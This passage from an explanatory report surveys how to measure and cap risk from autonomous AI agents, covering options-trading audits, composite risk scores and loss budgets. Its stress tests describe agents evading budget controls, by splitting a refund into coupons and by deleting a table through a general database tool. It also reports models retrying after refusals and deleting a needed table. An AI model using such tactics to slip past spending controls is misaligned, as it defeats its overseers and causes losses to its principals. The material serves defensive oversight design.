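| 99% ES | $23,546 | $27,863 | 18% |

ES is more sensitive in both comparisons, but the difference is modest for the two measures Basel swapped (the first two rows). This sensitivity may not be a fault, because the two models give different estimates of how bad the worst days are, and a measure of the worst days should reflect that difference.

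Kou and Peng also question subadditivity. They argue that a merger can create risk, citing Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch in 2008, and that a rule favouring combined portfolios may encourage banks to become too big to fail. They also cite research showing that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for most assets, except those with extremely fat tails.

Diversification is not always desirable either. Guégan and Tarrant repeat a puzzle about someone stranded on an island with three springs, any of which may be poisoned. Drinking from all three only increases the chance of poisoning. Similarly, if a loss of $100 would bankrupt the firm, lending to two borrowers instead of one raises the chance of bankruptcy from 4% to 7.84%. An agent that copies customer records to five services instead of one creates the same problem if a single leak would be ruinous.

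For most portfolios, a smaller loss is better than a larger one, which expected shortfall (ES) reflects but value at risk (VaR) may not. An overseer can use both, since the same calculation produces them. A large gap between them is a warning that the worst losses are much larger than the VaR threshold.

### The worst reachable loss

ES can still fail to show how large an extreme loss could be. Kou and Peng construct a series of portfolios in which the largest loss grows without limit while its probability shrinks, and the ES stays the same. Guégan and Tarrant therefore want banks to report the maximum loss as well. In one of their examples, two portfolios have the same 95% VaR and 95% ES, but the maximum loss is 50% higher for one than for the other.

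For agents, it makes sense to include what the agent could do next as well as what it already holds. The worst reachable loss is the largest loss that any action open to the agent could cause. If the agent with the five-asset ledger can only buy and sell assets outright, without borrowing, the worst reachable loss is $100,000. The overseer can work this out without any price history.

The worst reachable loss would also be $100,000 if the portfolio consisted entirely of government bonds, and it would not change as the agent moved all the money into asset A. Kou and Peng give a related warning about measures that depend heavily on extreme events, with the example that someone who counted being killed by a car as an infinite loss would never go for a walk. The worst reachable loss is more useful for checking whether an agent could lose more than its principal can afford than for ranking agents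 that pass this test.

Options show why the check is worth making. A call option gives its owner the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell them. The buyer can lose only the price of the option, called the premium. The seller keeps the premium but must complete the trade if the buyer chooses to make it. Someone who sells a call without owning the shares may have to buy them at the market price, however high, so the possible loss has no upper limit.

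*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trade in which an agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95 and collects a net $1 per share. If the share price falls to zero, the agent loses $100 per share on the put it sold, gains $95 on the put it bought and keeps the $1, for a loss of $4 per share, or $400 for the contract. Without the second put, the loss would be $99 per share, or $9,900 for the contract, less the small cost of the second put. The agent sells the same number of contracts and makes the same bet on the share price in both cases, so a limit on contracts sold would treat the two trades alike.

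A computer can make this calculation before it sends an order. When all the options in a trade expire on the same day, the profit or loss at expiry follows a straight line between one strike and the next. The computer can therefore find the largest possible loss by checking the result at a share price of zero and at each strike, unless losses keep growing above the highest strike, in which case the loss is unbounded.

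### An audit of options-trading agents

Wang and Saxena used this idea to audit systems that let language models trade options. They ran six searches on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468. The researchers read those 468 and kept the 215 in which a language model made, proposed or vetted options decisions using options data. Developers had created 129 of the 215 in the two weeks around one hackathon.

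The researchers examined 26 systems in depth, some of which came from outside the GitHub searches. They included all eight agent interfaces they found at brokers, both academic systems that qualified, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, a rough sign of popularity on GitHub. They chose the remaining nine, all less popular projects, to cover a range of designs, so the totals for all 26 do not show how common a feature is, and the other 17 systems are a better guide.

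For each system, they recorded the most permissive settings that the documentation or code allowed, taking the broker's restrictions into account. They used fixed rules to assign one of four categories of worst loss:

| Worst reachable loss | What the agent can do | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give advice or veto trades | 6 |
| Premium | Buy options | 1 |
| Assignment | Trade spreads, or sell options against cash or shares in the account | 6 |
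| Unbounded | Sell options with nothing to cover them | 13 |

The 13 systems with unbounded losses include six of the eight broker interfaces and seven of the 16 open-source projects. Of the 17 systems that the researchers did not pick for their design, 11 could reach unbounded losses.

The categories are less informative than dollar amounts. "Assignment" means the buyer of an option uses it and the seller has to honor it, for instance by buying 100 shares at the strike price. An agent that sells the $100 put and sets aside cash to cover it can still lose $9,900 if the shares become worthless. The cash ensures that the account can pay, but it doesn't reduce the principal's loss.

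The audit also covered 18 safeguards. A safeguard received full marks only if the system enforced it outside the language model, since an instruction in a prompt can fail when someone manipulates the text the model reads. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, only four calculated a maximum loss and enforced it before trading. Ten had a cap on orders or mandatory human approval that the agent could not remove. These checks did not prevent the worst case, since four of the 13 systems with unbounded losses had one.

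None of the 26 systems authenticated the news and other text they read, or compared market data with an independent source. None had fixed rules for handling assignment, and none documented a full test against attackers. The broker Webull had written limits on the value and quantity of orders, but its checks on options orders never used them. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation required customers to approve every order, but both could still reach unbounded losses. Wang and Saxena note that a spread without its protective option looks like a routine trade that earns a premium, so a customer might well approve it.

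These results describe what the systems permit, not how often anything goes wrong. The researchers found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. They scored documentation and code, so a system in use may have safeguards they missed, or may have switched off ones they counted. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score the 13 added later, and no second person scored them independently. A customer's account may also have a lower permission level than the audit assumed.

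Even so, human traders have suffered the same kind of loss. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options. After the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that they had lost everything and might still owe their broker money.

### What data each measure needs

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| VaR | A value for every holding, and enough comparable periods to estimate how often losses pass a threshold |
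| ES | The same, plus reliable estimates of how large the losses beyond the threshold are |
| Worst reachable loss | A complete list of what the agent can do, and an upper limit on the loss from each action |

For holdings in established markets, an overseer can estimate VaR and ES even if the agent started yesterday, because the estimates use the assets' price history. Risks that come from the agent's own behaviour are harder to estimate. The DX Terminal Pro event lasted only 21 days, and in a sample of 21 daily results, the 99% VaR and the 99% ES are both the worst day. Pooling the records of all 3,505 agents would give more than 73,000 daily results, but these would be far from independent, since the agents shared a model. Developers also replace models and rewrite prompts, after which the old record may be a poor guide to the new agent's behaviour.

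Actions outside markets often lack both a price and a history of losses. Suppose an agent has run a database command 300 times without harm. If each run had a 1% chance of destroying the database, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk that most principals would find unacceptable. Estimating ES would also require a dollar value for the loss of the database, which the ledger does not contain.

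Calculating the worst reachable loss requires less information in such cases, but someone still has to supply the upper limit. For a database with backups, the limit might be the cost of restoring the latest copy and replacing everything added since it was made. The principal can estimate that cost before giving the agent access, without knowing how likely the agent is to make a mistake.

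## How are permissions, compute and other unpriced resources scored?

If the principal knows what it would cost to restore a database, an overseer can use dollars to compare the risk to the database with the agent's trades. Many other things an agent holds or uses are harder to compare. An agent might have a password to a billing system, the right to delete files, some hours of computing time and an allowance of language-model tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). These have no common unit, so an overseer cannot simply add them up.

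Designers mostly either report each resource separately, usually as a share of a limit, or rate several qualities on a scale and combine the ratings into a composite score. A composite score is quicker to read, but it depends heavily on the scales and weights its designers chose.

### Use as a share of a budget

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving an agent a budget for every resource it consumes. They cite a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their example of a budget allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external costs. Dividing the amount used by the budget turns each of these into a fraction, and the summary is the largest fraction:

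utilisation = max(time elapsed / time allowed, c₁/b₁, …, c_n/b_n)

Here c is the amount used and b is the budget. An overseer could ask for a warning when the result passes 80%.

One of Ye and Tan's experiments shows how much the choice between a maximum and an average can matter. Two agents, one writing code and the other testing it, worked through 70 programming problems under fixed limits:

| Resource | Average use | Budget | Share used |
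|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3,461 | 50,000 | 7% |
| Rounds of revision | 1.71 | 3 | 57% |
| Calls to the model | 4.5 | 6 | 75% |

On a problem with exactly this usage, the maximum would be 75% and the average 46%. The maximum is the better warning, because the contract ends as soon as the agents exhaust any one budget. The designer could also easily lower the average to 35% by adding a fourth resource that the agents never touched, while the maximum would stay at 75%.

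The maximum is the same whether the agents have used 75% of one budget or 75% of all of them, so an overseer should at least see which resource produced the number. An average may be more useful for planning, such as checking whether a fleet's budgets are too generous overall.

Both numbers measure how close an agent is to its limits, which may have little to do with exposure. An agent that has used 75% of a $5 allowance looks the same as one that has used 75% of $50,000, and doubling a budget halves the ratio without changing what the agent does. Even an idle agent triggers the warning once 80% of its time has passed.

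A warning can also come too late, because the system can count a call's tokens only after the call has finished. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The warning threshold should therefore leave room for at least one large call.

Permissions fit this scheme badly. An agent does not use up a password by logging in, and a ban on deletions is a budget of zero, which makes the ratio undefined. *Agent Contracts* handles permissions with a separate list of the tools an agent may use. The list can prevent an action but does not show how dangerous the permitted tools are.

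The experiments mainly tested whether budgets restrain agents, and none tested whether the maximum helps an overseer. In the programming experiment, agents with budgets used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without budgets, but this difference could be due to chance. The agents with budgets had half as many rounds and received updates on what remained, so the experiment does not show which change reduced token use.

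### Rating a single action

A composite score can cover permissions and other things that have no budget. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action an agent proposes. A language model, with optional corrections from a person, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk, such as privacy and reversibility. It can rate a dimension separately for each relevant context, such as an untrusted website. The ratings combine into a "gamma" score:

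γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_{c|d} × s_{c,d})

In this formula, s is the rating for dimension d in context c, p is the weight of that context within the dimension, and u is the weight of the dimension. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a weighted average of the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. With the paper's sample thresholds, the system approves an action automatically if it scores below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers it to a person above 60.

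In the paper's only worked example, an agent is about to enter someone's personal data on an untrusted website to open an account. The action rates 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, and its overall score is 58. The agent therefore pauses, asks which email address to use and verifies the user's identity.

Averaging can hide one very bad rating among many good ones, so *AURA* also reports the variance of the ratings, σ², and an optional concentration coefficient:

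concentration = 200 × σ

The standard deviation σ of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the coefficient runs from 0 to 100. If the score is low but the variance is high, the paper recommends reviewing the outliers.

The sample thresholds, however, use only the score. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest weighting general principles at 50%, industry rules at 40% and risks specific to the action at 10%. Suppose an action rates 1, the worst possible, on its specific risks and 0.2 on everything else. Its score is 28, so the system approves it automatically, even though its concentration coefficient is 48. An overseer who adopted these thresholds would need a second rule to take the coefficient into account.

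The coefficient is also poor at detecting a single severe risk. It is highest when half the weight is on ratings of 1 and half on ratings of 0. If only one of 100 equally weighted ratings is 1 and the rest are 0, the coefficient is 20, whereas an HHI of the contributions to the score would be at its maximum of 1. The highest rating would be a simpler warning. *AURA* does not compare its scores with expert judgements or with what went wrong after an action, so its accuracy is unknown.

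### Rating a whole agent

Other scores apply to the agent instead of the action. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose an Agency-Risk Index as part of a larger system for supervising agents. They wrote the paper at the bank Barclays, in the department that manages the risks of the bank's models. The index covers twelve criteria, each rated from 0 to 3:

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
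| Autonomy | Planning, managing goals, coordinating resources, authority to decide |
| Adaptability | Changing strategy, learning from results, responding to new environments, adjusting to other parties |
| Continuity | Memory, carrying work across sessions, tracking complex tasks, accumulating knowledge |

For authority to decide, 0 means that a person approves every action, and 3 means that the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. The formula is:

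ARI = (1/3) × Σ_d (1/12 × Σ_c s_{d,c})

Here, s is the rating on criterion c of dimension d. Every dimension has four criteria, so the index is the sum of the twelve ratings divided by 36. An index up to 0.25 puts an agent in the lowest of four tiers, and the other cut-offs are 0.50 and 0.75. Agents in higher tiers receive more frequent monitoring and more kinds of control.

None of the twelve criteria concerns money or whether actions are reversible, so an agent would have the same index with a practice account as with a bank's trading account. The paper covers money and reversibility in a separate table of context ratings, where a possible loss below $10,000 is low risk and one above $100,000 is high risk.

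The ratings also require judgement, and the paper does not test whether two people would give an agent the same rating. Basing ratings on code might make them more consistent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the code that runs the agent, without running the agent.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, include possible harm in the score itself. Their formula is:

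R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm an incorrect output could cause. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, when a person approves every action, to 5, when nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score (T) adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, and is capped at 20. The maximum overall score is 38. Tier 1, the riskiest, starts at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2.

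The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the paper's hypothetical agents indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. It would score 32 without the cap or the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, but the formula gives it 9.2, which is in Tier 3. Its tool score of 20 is still higher than the 13 for an agent that executes trades.

Adding tools can by itself move an agent to a higher tier unless impact times autonomy (I × A) is small, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that it never can. Their collateral valuation agent has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, so it would score 12.6 with no tools. Fourteen tools that only read internal data would raise the score to 15.4 and move the agent up from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

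The autonomy scale has a more serious weakness. Human approval of every action cuts I × A to a fifth of its value under full autonomy, but most testers in Anthropic's controlled study approved a dangerous command. If approval works that badly in practice, the formula lowers the score far too much. The definitions of impact and autonomy also overlap, since the paper's example of an impact of 10 is an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation.

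Neither paper tests whether agents with higher scores cause larger losses. *MI9* evaluates its whole supervision system on 1,033 scenarios that a language model generated, and a language model also judges the results. It reports that the system detected 99.81% of violations, but this rate is for the whole system and is little evidence of how well the index works. *Recursive Governance* simulates 17 invented agents to study how one agent's failure affects others and whether a monitor notices changes in reasoning. Its impact and autonomy ratings are inputs to that simulation.

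### What adding ratings can mean

Suppose one agent rates 3 on all four autonomy criteria in *MI9* and 0 on the other eight. It sets its own goals, delegates to other agents and acts without approval, but it has no memory and never changes its strategy. Its index is 12/36, or 1/3. A second agent rates 1 on all twelve criteria. It makes short, fixed plans, needs approval for external actions and remembers only the current session. Its index is also 12/36, so both agents are in the second tier.

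This tie depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. The ratings are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not the distance between levels. A 3 is more than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may be much larger than the step from 0 to 1. The designers could have kept the same descriptions and numbered the levels differently:

| Numbers for the four levels | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
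|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 1, 3, 9 | 36 | 12 |
| 0, 4, 5, 6 | 24 | 48 |

Adding an agent's ratings across criteria is meaningful only if someone can justify both the size of each step and treating a step in memory as equal to a step in authority to decide. Otherwise, two agents can be safely compared only if one rates at least as high as the other on every criterion. For any other pair, some choice of numbers for each criterion would reverse the order.

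Wang and colleagues justify weighting the three dimensions equally by arguing that each creates a different problem for oversight. Autonomy requires controls on authorisation, adaptability requires monitoring of behaviour, and continuity requires oversight of what the agent stores. This argument supports reporting the three scores separately more than it supports averaging them.

The same difficulty affects scores for narrower skills. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes a Tool Dexterity Index that gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. Two missed opportunities therefore lower the score as much as one misuse, and a pointless search counts the same as a deleted table. The survey groups its metrics under five dimensions and does not combine them.

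Risk managers have long argued about similar problems with risk matrices, which are tables that turn frequency and severity ratings into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rates a smaller risk above a larger one.

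For example, suppose a matrix rates likelihood and severity as either high or low. A chance of at least 10% a year counts as high likelihood, and a loss of at least $10,000 counts as high severity. A hazard with an 11% chance of costing $10,000 gets top priority because it is high on both, although its expected loss is only $1,100 a year. A hazard with a 9% chance of costing $1 million gets a lower priority because only its severity is high, although its expected loss is $90,000 a year.

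Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse-than-random decisions, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Agents' risks may often follow this pattern. An agent might overpay for something small every week but delete a production database once in several years.

The critique applies most directly to the product I × A, which resembles a matrix with autonomy in place of frequency, and less directly to the Agency-Risk Index, which rates capabilities instead of hazards. But errors in the index would be harder to find, because an analyst can check a matrix against expected losses and has no comparable benchmark for the index.

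Critics of risk matrices disagree about the remedy. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For agents, that would mean estimating a probability and a residual loss for each action, which is often difficult for the same reasons designers used ratings.

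### Rating nearly a million tool calls

For a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. It also rated how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each rating within each cluster.

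They kept the averages separate, which avoids having to decide how much autonomy is worth in units of risk. The last two columns below show what would have happened if they had combined them:

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 48.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
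| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

Adding the ratings would rank routine system checks above moving reactive chemicals, while multiplying them would reverse that order. Both methods would rank cryptocurrency trading above retrieving medical records, even though trading's risk rating is half as high.

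Anthropic did not define each level of the 1 to 10 risk scale. It left the ratings to Claude's judgement so that Claude could consider factors the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers treat the ratings as useful for comparing actions, but not as precise measurements of any one action. They could not tell whether trades were real or simulated, and they suspect that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A rating of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading is therefore little help to someone deciding how much money to give a trading agent.

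Simple yes-or-no classifications may be easier to interpret. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for very simple ones (87%). In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

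Each rating covers a single call. Anthropic could not reliably link calls from the same customer into a session, so a harmful sequence of individually harmless calls could receive only low ratings. The study also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so it could have missed unusual and dangerous uses.

### The case for triage

Composite scores are mostly meant to help decide where to direct limited attention. A bank with hundreds of agents cannot examine them all equally closely, and a rough score can help if it puts them in a better order for review than chance or habit would. Writing down the ratings also lets others challenge the judgements behind them. Narayanan and Nagaraj, for instance, want the head of the business line to assign the impact rating and the chief risk officer to countersign it.

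Scoring errors are tolerable when a low score only delays an action's review. They matter much more when a low score means the action is approved without review, as with the sample thresholds in *AURA*.

*Recursive Governance* makes a similar separation. Its rule blocks an agent, whatever that agent's own score, if any agent whose work it depends on has failed. A second score adds penalties for failed and blocked agents upstream to show how badly the failure has affected the agent. In the simulation, the trading agent's failure raised this second score from 4.8 to 29.8 for a tool that formats reports. A working agent that reports on the bank's capital scored 29.0, so a simple threshold at 29 would have blocked both.

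An overseer who triages agents by composite score can guard against the worst effects of averaging by setting minimum tiers. They could put any agent that has full authority to decide, or can make irreversible changes, in at least the third of the four tiers in *MI9*, however low its other ratings are. This would separate the two agents that tied at 1/3, because only the first can act without approval.

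## Can a running total of possible loss keep agents within a limit?

A loss budget is a fixed allowance of possible loss, and software deducts each action's estimated loss from it before the action goes ahead. The estimates are in dollars, so an overseer can add them up, which wouldn't be meaningful with ratings from 0 to 3. A loss budget limits the damage an agent's actions could do, whereas Ye and Tan's budgets limit what the agent uses up, such as tokens.

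Two 2026 preprints develop this idea in detail. Chen estimates the possible loss from the actions of one agent at a time, while Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, keep one running total for a whole fleet. In both cases the researchers tested their own designs, mostly on simulations and recorded agent behaviour.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose a firm accepts at most $10,000 of possible loss a day from its purchasing agents, and today's orders have already taken up $8,000. An agent proposes another order, for $6,000. The software then takes four steps:

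1. It classifies the action. This one is an order from a supplier that usually gives partial refunds.
2. It estimates the residual loss, which is what the firm would still lose after refunds and other recovery, at a stated confidence. If the firm would get back at least half of the money in 95% of cases, the estimate is $3,000.
3. It tries to reserve that sum. The total would come to $11,000, which is over the limit.
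4. It refuses the order or asks a person to decide. If today's orders had taken up only $5,000, it would have allowed this one and raised the total to $8,000.

If the agent later cancels an order, the software releases the reserved money. The software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise two agents could both see the same $3,000 free and both spend it, which is the problem InfoQ raised about parallel payments from Cloudflare's wallets.

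The classes can be simple. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four: those that change nothing outside the agent, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those that nothing can undo or compensate for. Once the agent has taken an action, a better model or prompt cannot lower the cost of reversing it.

The agent should not choose the class, because it could describe a final payment as refundable. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a registry assigns the class using evidence such as the tool's identity and the request's destination address. If the registry cannot identify an action, it applies the highest rate among the classes that might fit.

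### Charging relative to a safe default

Chen sorts actions into seven classes and pairs each with a safe default, a less risky action that the system carries out when the budget is too small:

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | None needed |
| Additive write | Add a row to a table | None needed |
| Low monetary | Issue a coupon below a set cap | None needed |
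| Modifying write | Overwrite an address | Record what would change |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| High monetary | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

Actions in the first three rows of the table go ahead without adding to the running total. That keeps routine work moving, but it relies on actions being classified correctly. Under these rules, giving an account an administrator role might count as adding a row, even though it greatly increases what the agent could do next.

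For the other four classes, the charge is the difference between two risks:

charge = max{0, ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss under the safe default)}

Here ρ is again the measured risk of a loss. The formula subtracts the risk of the safe default because holding back can also cause losses. If paying an invoice has a risk of $500 and leaving it as a draft has a risk of $100 in late fees, the charge is $400. The contract fixes the safe default in advance, since an operator who could choose it later might pick a risky one to reduce the charge. The charge is never negative, so an action that reduces risk has a charge of zero and does not restore any of the budget.

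Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out the theory and uses this risk measure as the standard case:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)]

A larger γ gives more weight to extreme losses. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of only $10, but ρ is about $181 when γ is 0.005 and about $540 when γ is 0.01. Someone has to choose γ, and the same budget could let the agent take this risk ten times at the lower value but only three times at the higher one.

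### What the guarantee requires

The system cannot calculate each charge exactly, so it reserves an estimate plus a safety margin. Let L_s be the extra loss from action s and c_s the amount reserved for it. Chen's guarantee needs two conditions:

- given everything that has happened so far, L_s is at most c_s with a probability of at least 1 − α_s;
- the values of α_s over all the actions add up to no more than α.

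The total loss then stays within the total reserved throughout the agent's run with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are not independent. For example, to keep the overall chance of failure to at most 5% over 50 actions, the system could allow each action a 0.1% chance of exceeding its reserve.

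The first condition is hard to meet. A record of 1,000 similar actions would contain only about one loss beyond the 99.9% level, too few to estimate that level well. The estimate must also account for recent events, such as a supplier's bankruptcy that makes refunds less likely. Chen had not yet checked the condition against new data. Common methods of setting the safety margin assume that new actions resemble old ones, but an agent that responds to the charges may change what it proposes.

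Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the accounting. Chen rejects the stronger claim that charging for risk always leads to better outcomes. If an agent has no safer way to do a task, the budget stops the work. The agent's reward may also push it towards other harmful actions.

### How much authority a budget releases

Chen defines the Authority Frontier as the share of proposed authority that a system carries out at each budget. In most tests, this share gives more weight to riskier classes and larger sums. Capital@50 is the smallest budget that releases half of the proposed authority.

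Chen drew the curve for four environments. The database environment used 360 recorded sequences of proposals from three language models. The refund environment was a simulator with five customer-service cases. The other two used 30 recorded sequences each from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents.

| Environment | Budget to release 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
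| Refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

Chen's text in one place puts the database figure for 50% above 8,000, the largest budget in the main test. But it also reports that 55% of the authority was available at 8,000, which fits the 6,457 in the table.

The budget needed for half of the authority therefore varies 22-fold. Chen attributes this to how irreversible the riskiest actions are in each environment. That is plausible, but the spread depends heavily on the prices used in the tests. Deleting one database table requires a reserve of about 6,400, more than any budget in the refund row. Valuing the table differently would change the ratio.

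The shape of the curve may matter more to an overseer than Capital@50. In the database environment, with a budget of 6,250, no agent deleted a table and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, agents deleted a table in 53% of the sequences and the average loss was $947. The 4% increase quadrupled the loss because it made the budget just large enough for deleting a table, the most dangerous action. The airline curve has a similar jump between 500 and 750, where the budget becomes large enough for bookings. Someone setting a budget should know which action each increase would make possible.

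The refund simulator is the best evidence that a budget can do better than a fixed limit. A cap on each action released 75% of the authority and led to an average loss of $287, while a budget of 700 released 77% with a loss of $147. The simulator's losses included a penalty for refusing legitimate requests, so that blocking everything would not appear to be lossless. The penalty may have been too small to matter much, however, since a budget of 100 released only 20% of the authority and had a loss of just $13.

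### Three live models

Chen also let three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, propose actions on a working database. In one task the model had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and in the other it had to clear out rows marked as stale. Chen ran each model on each task five times under each of five combinations of rules and budgets, for a total of 150 runs.

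Without a budget, the mistakes cost $1,350 in the table task and $700 in the row task. With a budget of 500 and safe defaults, there was no loss in any of the 30 runs. This shows that the software enforced the reserves it required, but it is little evidence of whether those reserves were the right size, because each harmful action required a reserve more than ten times the budget. Any budget far below those reserves should have given the same result.

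A budget of 6,500 was large enough for the system to delete the table. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Each deletion reserved most of the budget but caused a loss of only $1,350, so the reserved amount was a poor forecast of the loss.

The models often tried again after a refusal. With a budget of 500, they proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further chargeable actions on average after the first refusal. GPT-4.1-mini was the least persistent of the three in the table task and the most persistent in the row task, so these results do not support a general ranking. Because of these repeated attempts, an overseer should count refusals as well as losses.

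### The same loss at a lower price

In stress tests, Chen checked whether an agent could cause the same loss at a lower charge by presenting the action differently. Renaming a permanent deletion as archiving did not lower the charge, because the system classified the action by its effect. Reading data first to find a more valuable target and changing the order of a set of actions also failed. Two other attempts succeeded under the original rules.

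One split a $500 refund into ten $50 coupons. The refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500, but each coupon was below the cap and therefore free. Chen's revised rules add up all the money that goes to the same customer and apply this formula to the total, E:

Φ(E) = 1.5 × max{0, E − 50}

Each new coupon uses as much of the budget as it adds to Φ, so ten coupons use 675 in total, the same as the refund. This rule alone would not have been enough, because the first coupon would use nothing and each later one would use 75, so a budget of 500 would still allow seven coupons, worth $350. The revised system therefore calculates the total for the whole set before it allows any part of it.

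The other successful attempt used a general database tool to send a command that deletes a table. The original rules classified this as an external commitment, with a charge of 230 instead of 1,000, and the system carried it out. Under the revised rules, the system reads the command inside the request. Chen tested this on particular patterns and does not claim that it secures databases in general.

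Adding up charges works only within one account, so an operator could still spread the coupons over several companies or agents, each with its own budget. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes settling everything under common control as one total. Someone then has to establish which accounts have the same owner, much as banks have to identify connected borrowers.

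### Fifty agents and one price alert

A fleet of agents can exceed a limit even if none of them is trying to evade it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a firm with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for its own product line. Each agent had a limit of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it could order. The firm was willing to lose up to $250,000 over a trading day.

The typical order was for about $15,000, and the firm recovered 75% of an order's value on average. For 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, an alert about rising prices made every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. With these settings, the expected number of proposals is about 125 during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

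The researchers ran the simulation 300 times. With limits only on individual agents, every order passed its checks, but the firm's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. The rush into one token in DX Terminal Pro followed a similar pattern, though the researchers there did not report it as a loss.

With a shared budget of $250,000, the firm stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs, though the true chance of exceeding it could be as high as 1.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The average loss was only 48% of the tolerance. The system counted 52% of each order's value against the budget, because the loss would be no greater than that in 95% of cases, but the average loss was 25% of the order's value. Reserving for a bad outcome on every order is cautious as long as outcomes are independent, because many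 better outcomes will offset the few bad ones.

The researchers then changed the size of the fleet. With limits on individual agents only, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The shared budget kept losses near 48% of the tolerance at every size. The multiple rose so high under individual limits because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 as the fleet grew, while 1,000 agents lost about twenty times as much as 50. A firm with 1,000 agents would probably accept a larger loss than a firm with 50, and might also lower each agent's limit.

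If each agent's limit were lowered to an equal share of the budget, the 50 agents would have $5,000 each. An order for $15,000 has a charge of $7,800, so most agents could not place a typical order, even on a day when the others bought nothing. A shared budget lets an agent use what the others do not need.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once losses reach the tolerance. Losses averaged 1.03 times the tolerance with instant information and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 time steps, which was little better than having no shared control. Coinbase's auto-stop has the same weakness.

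### When the charges are wrong

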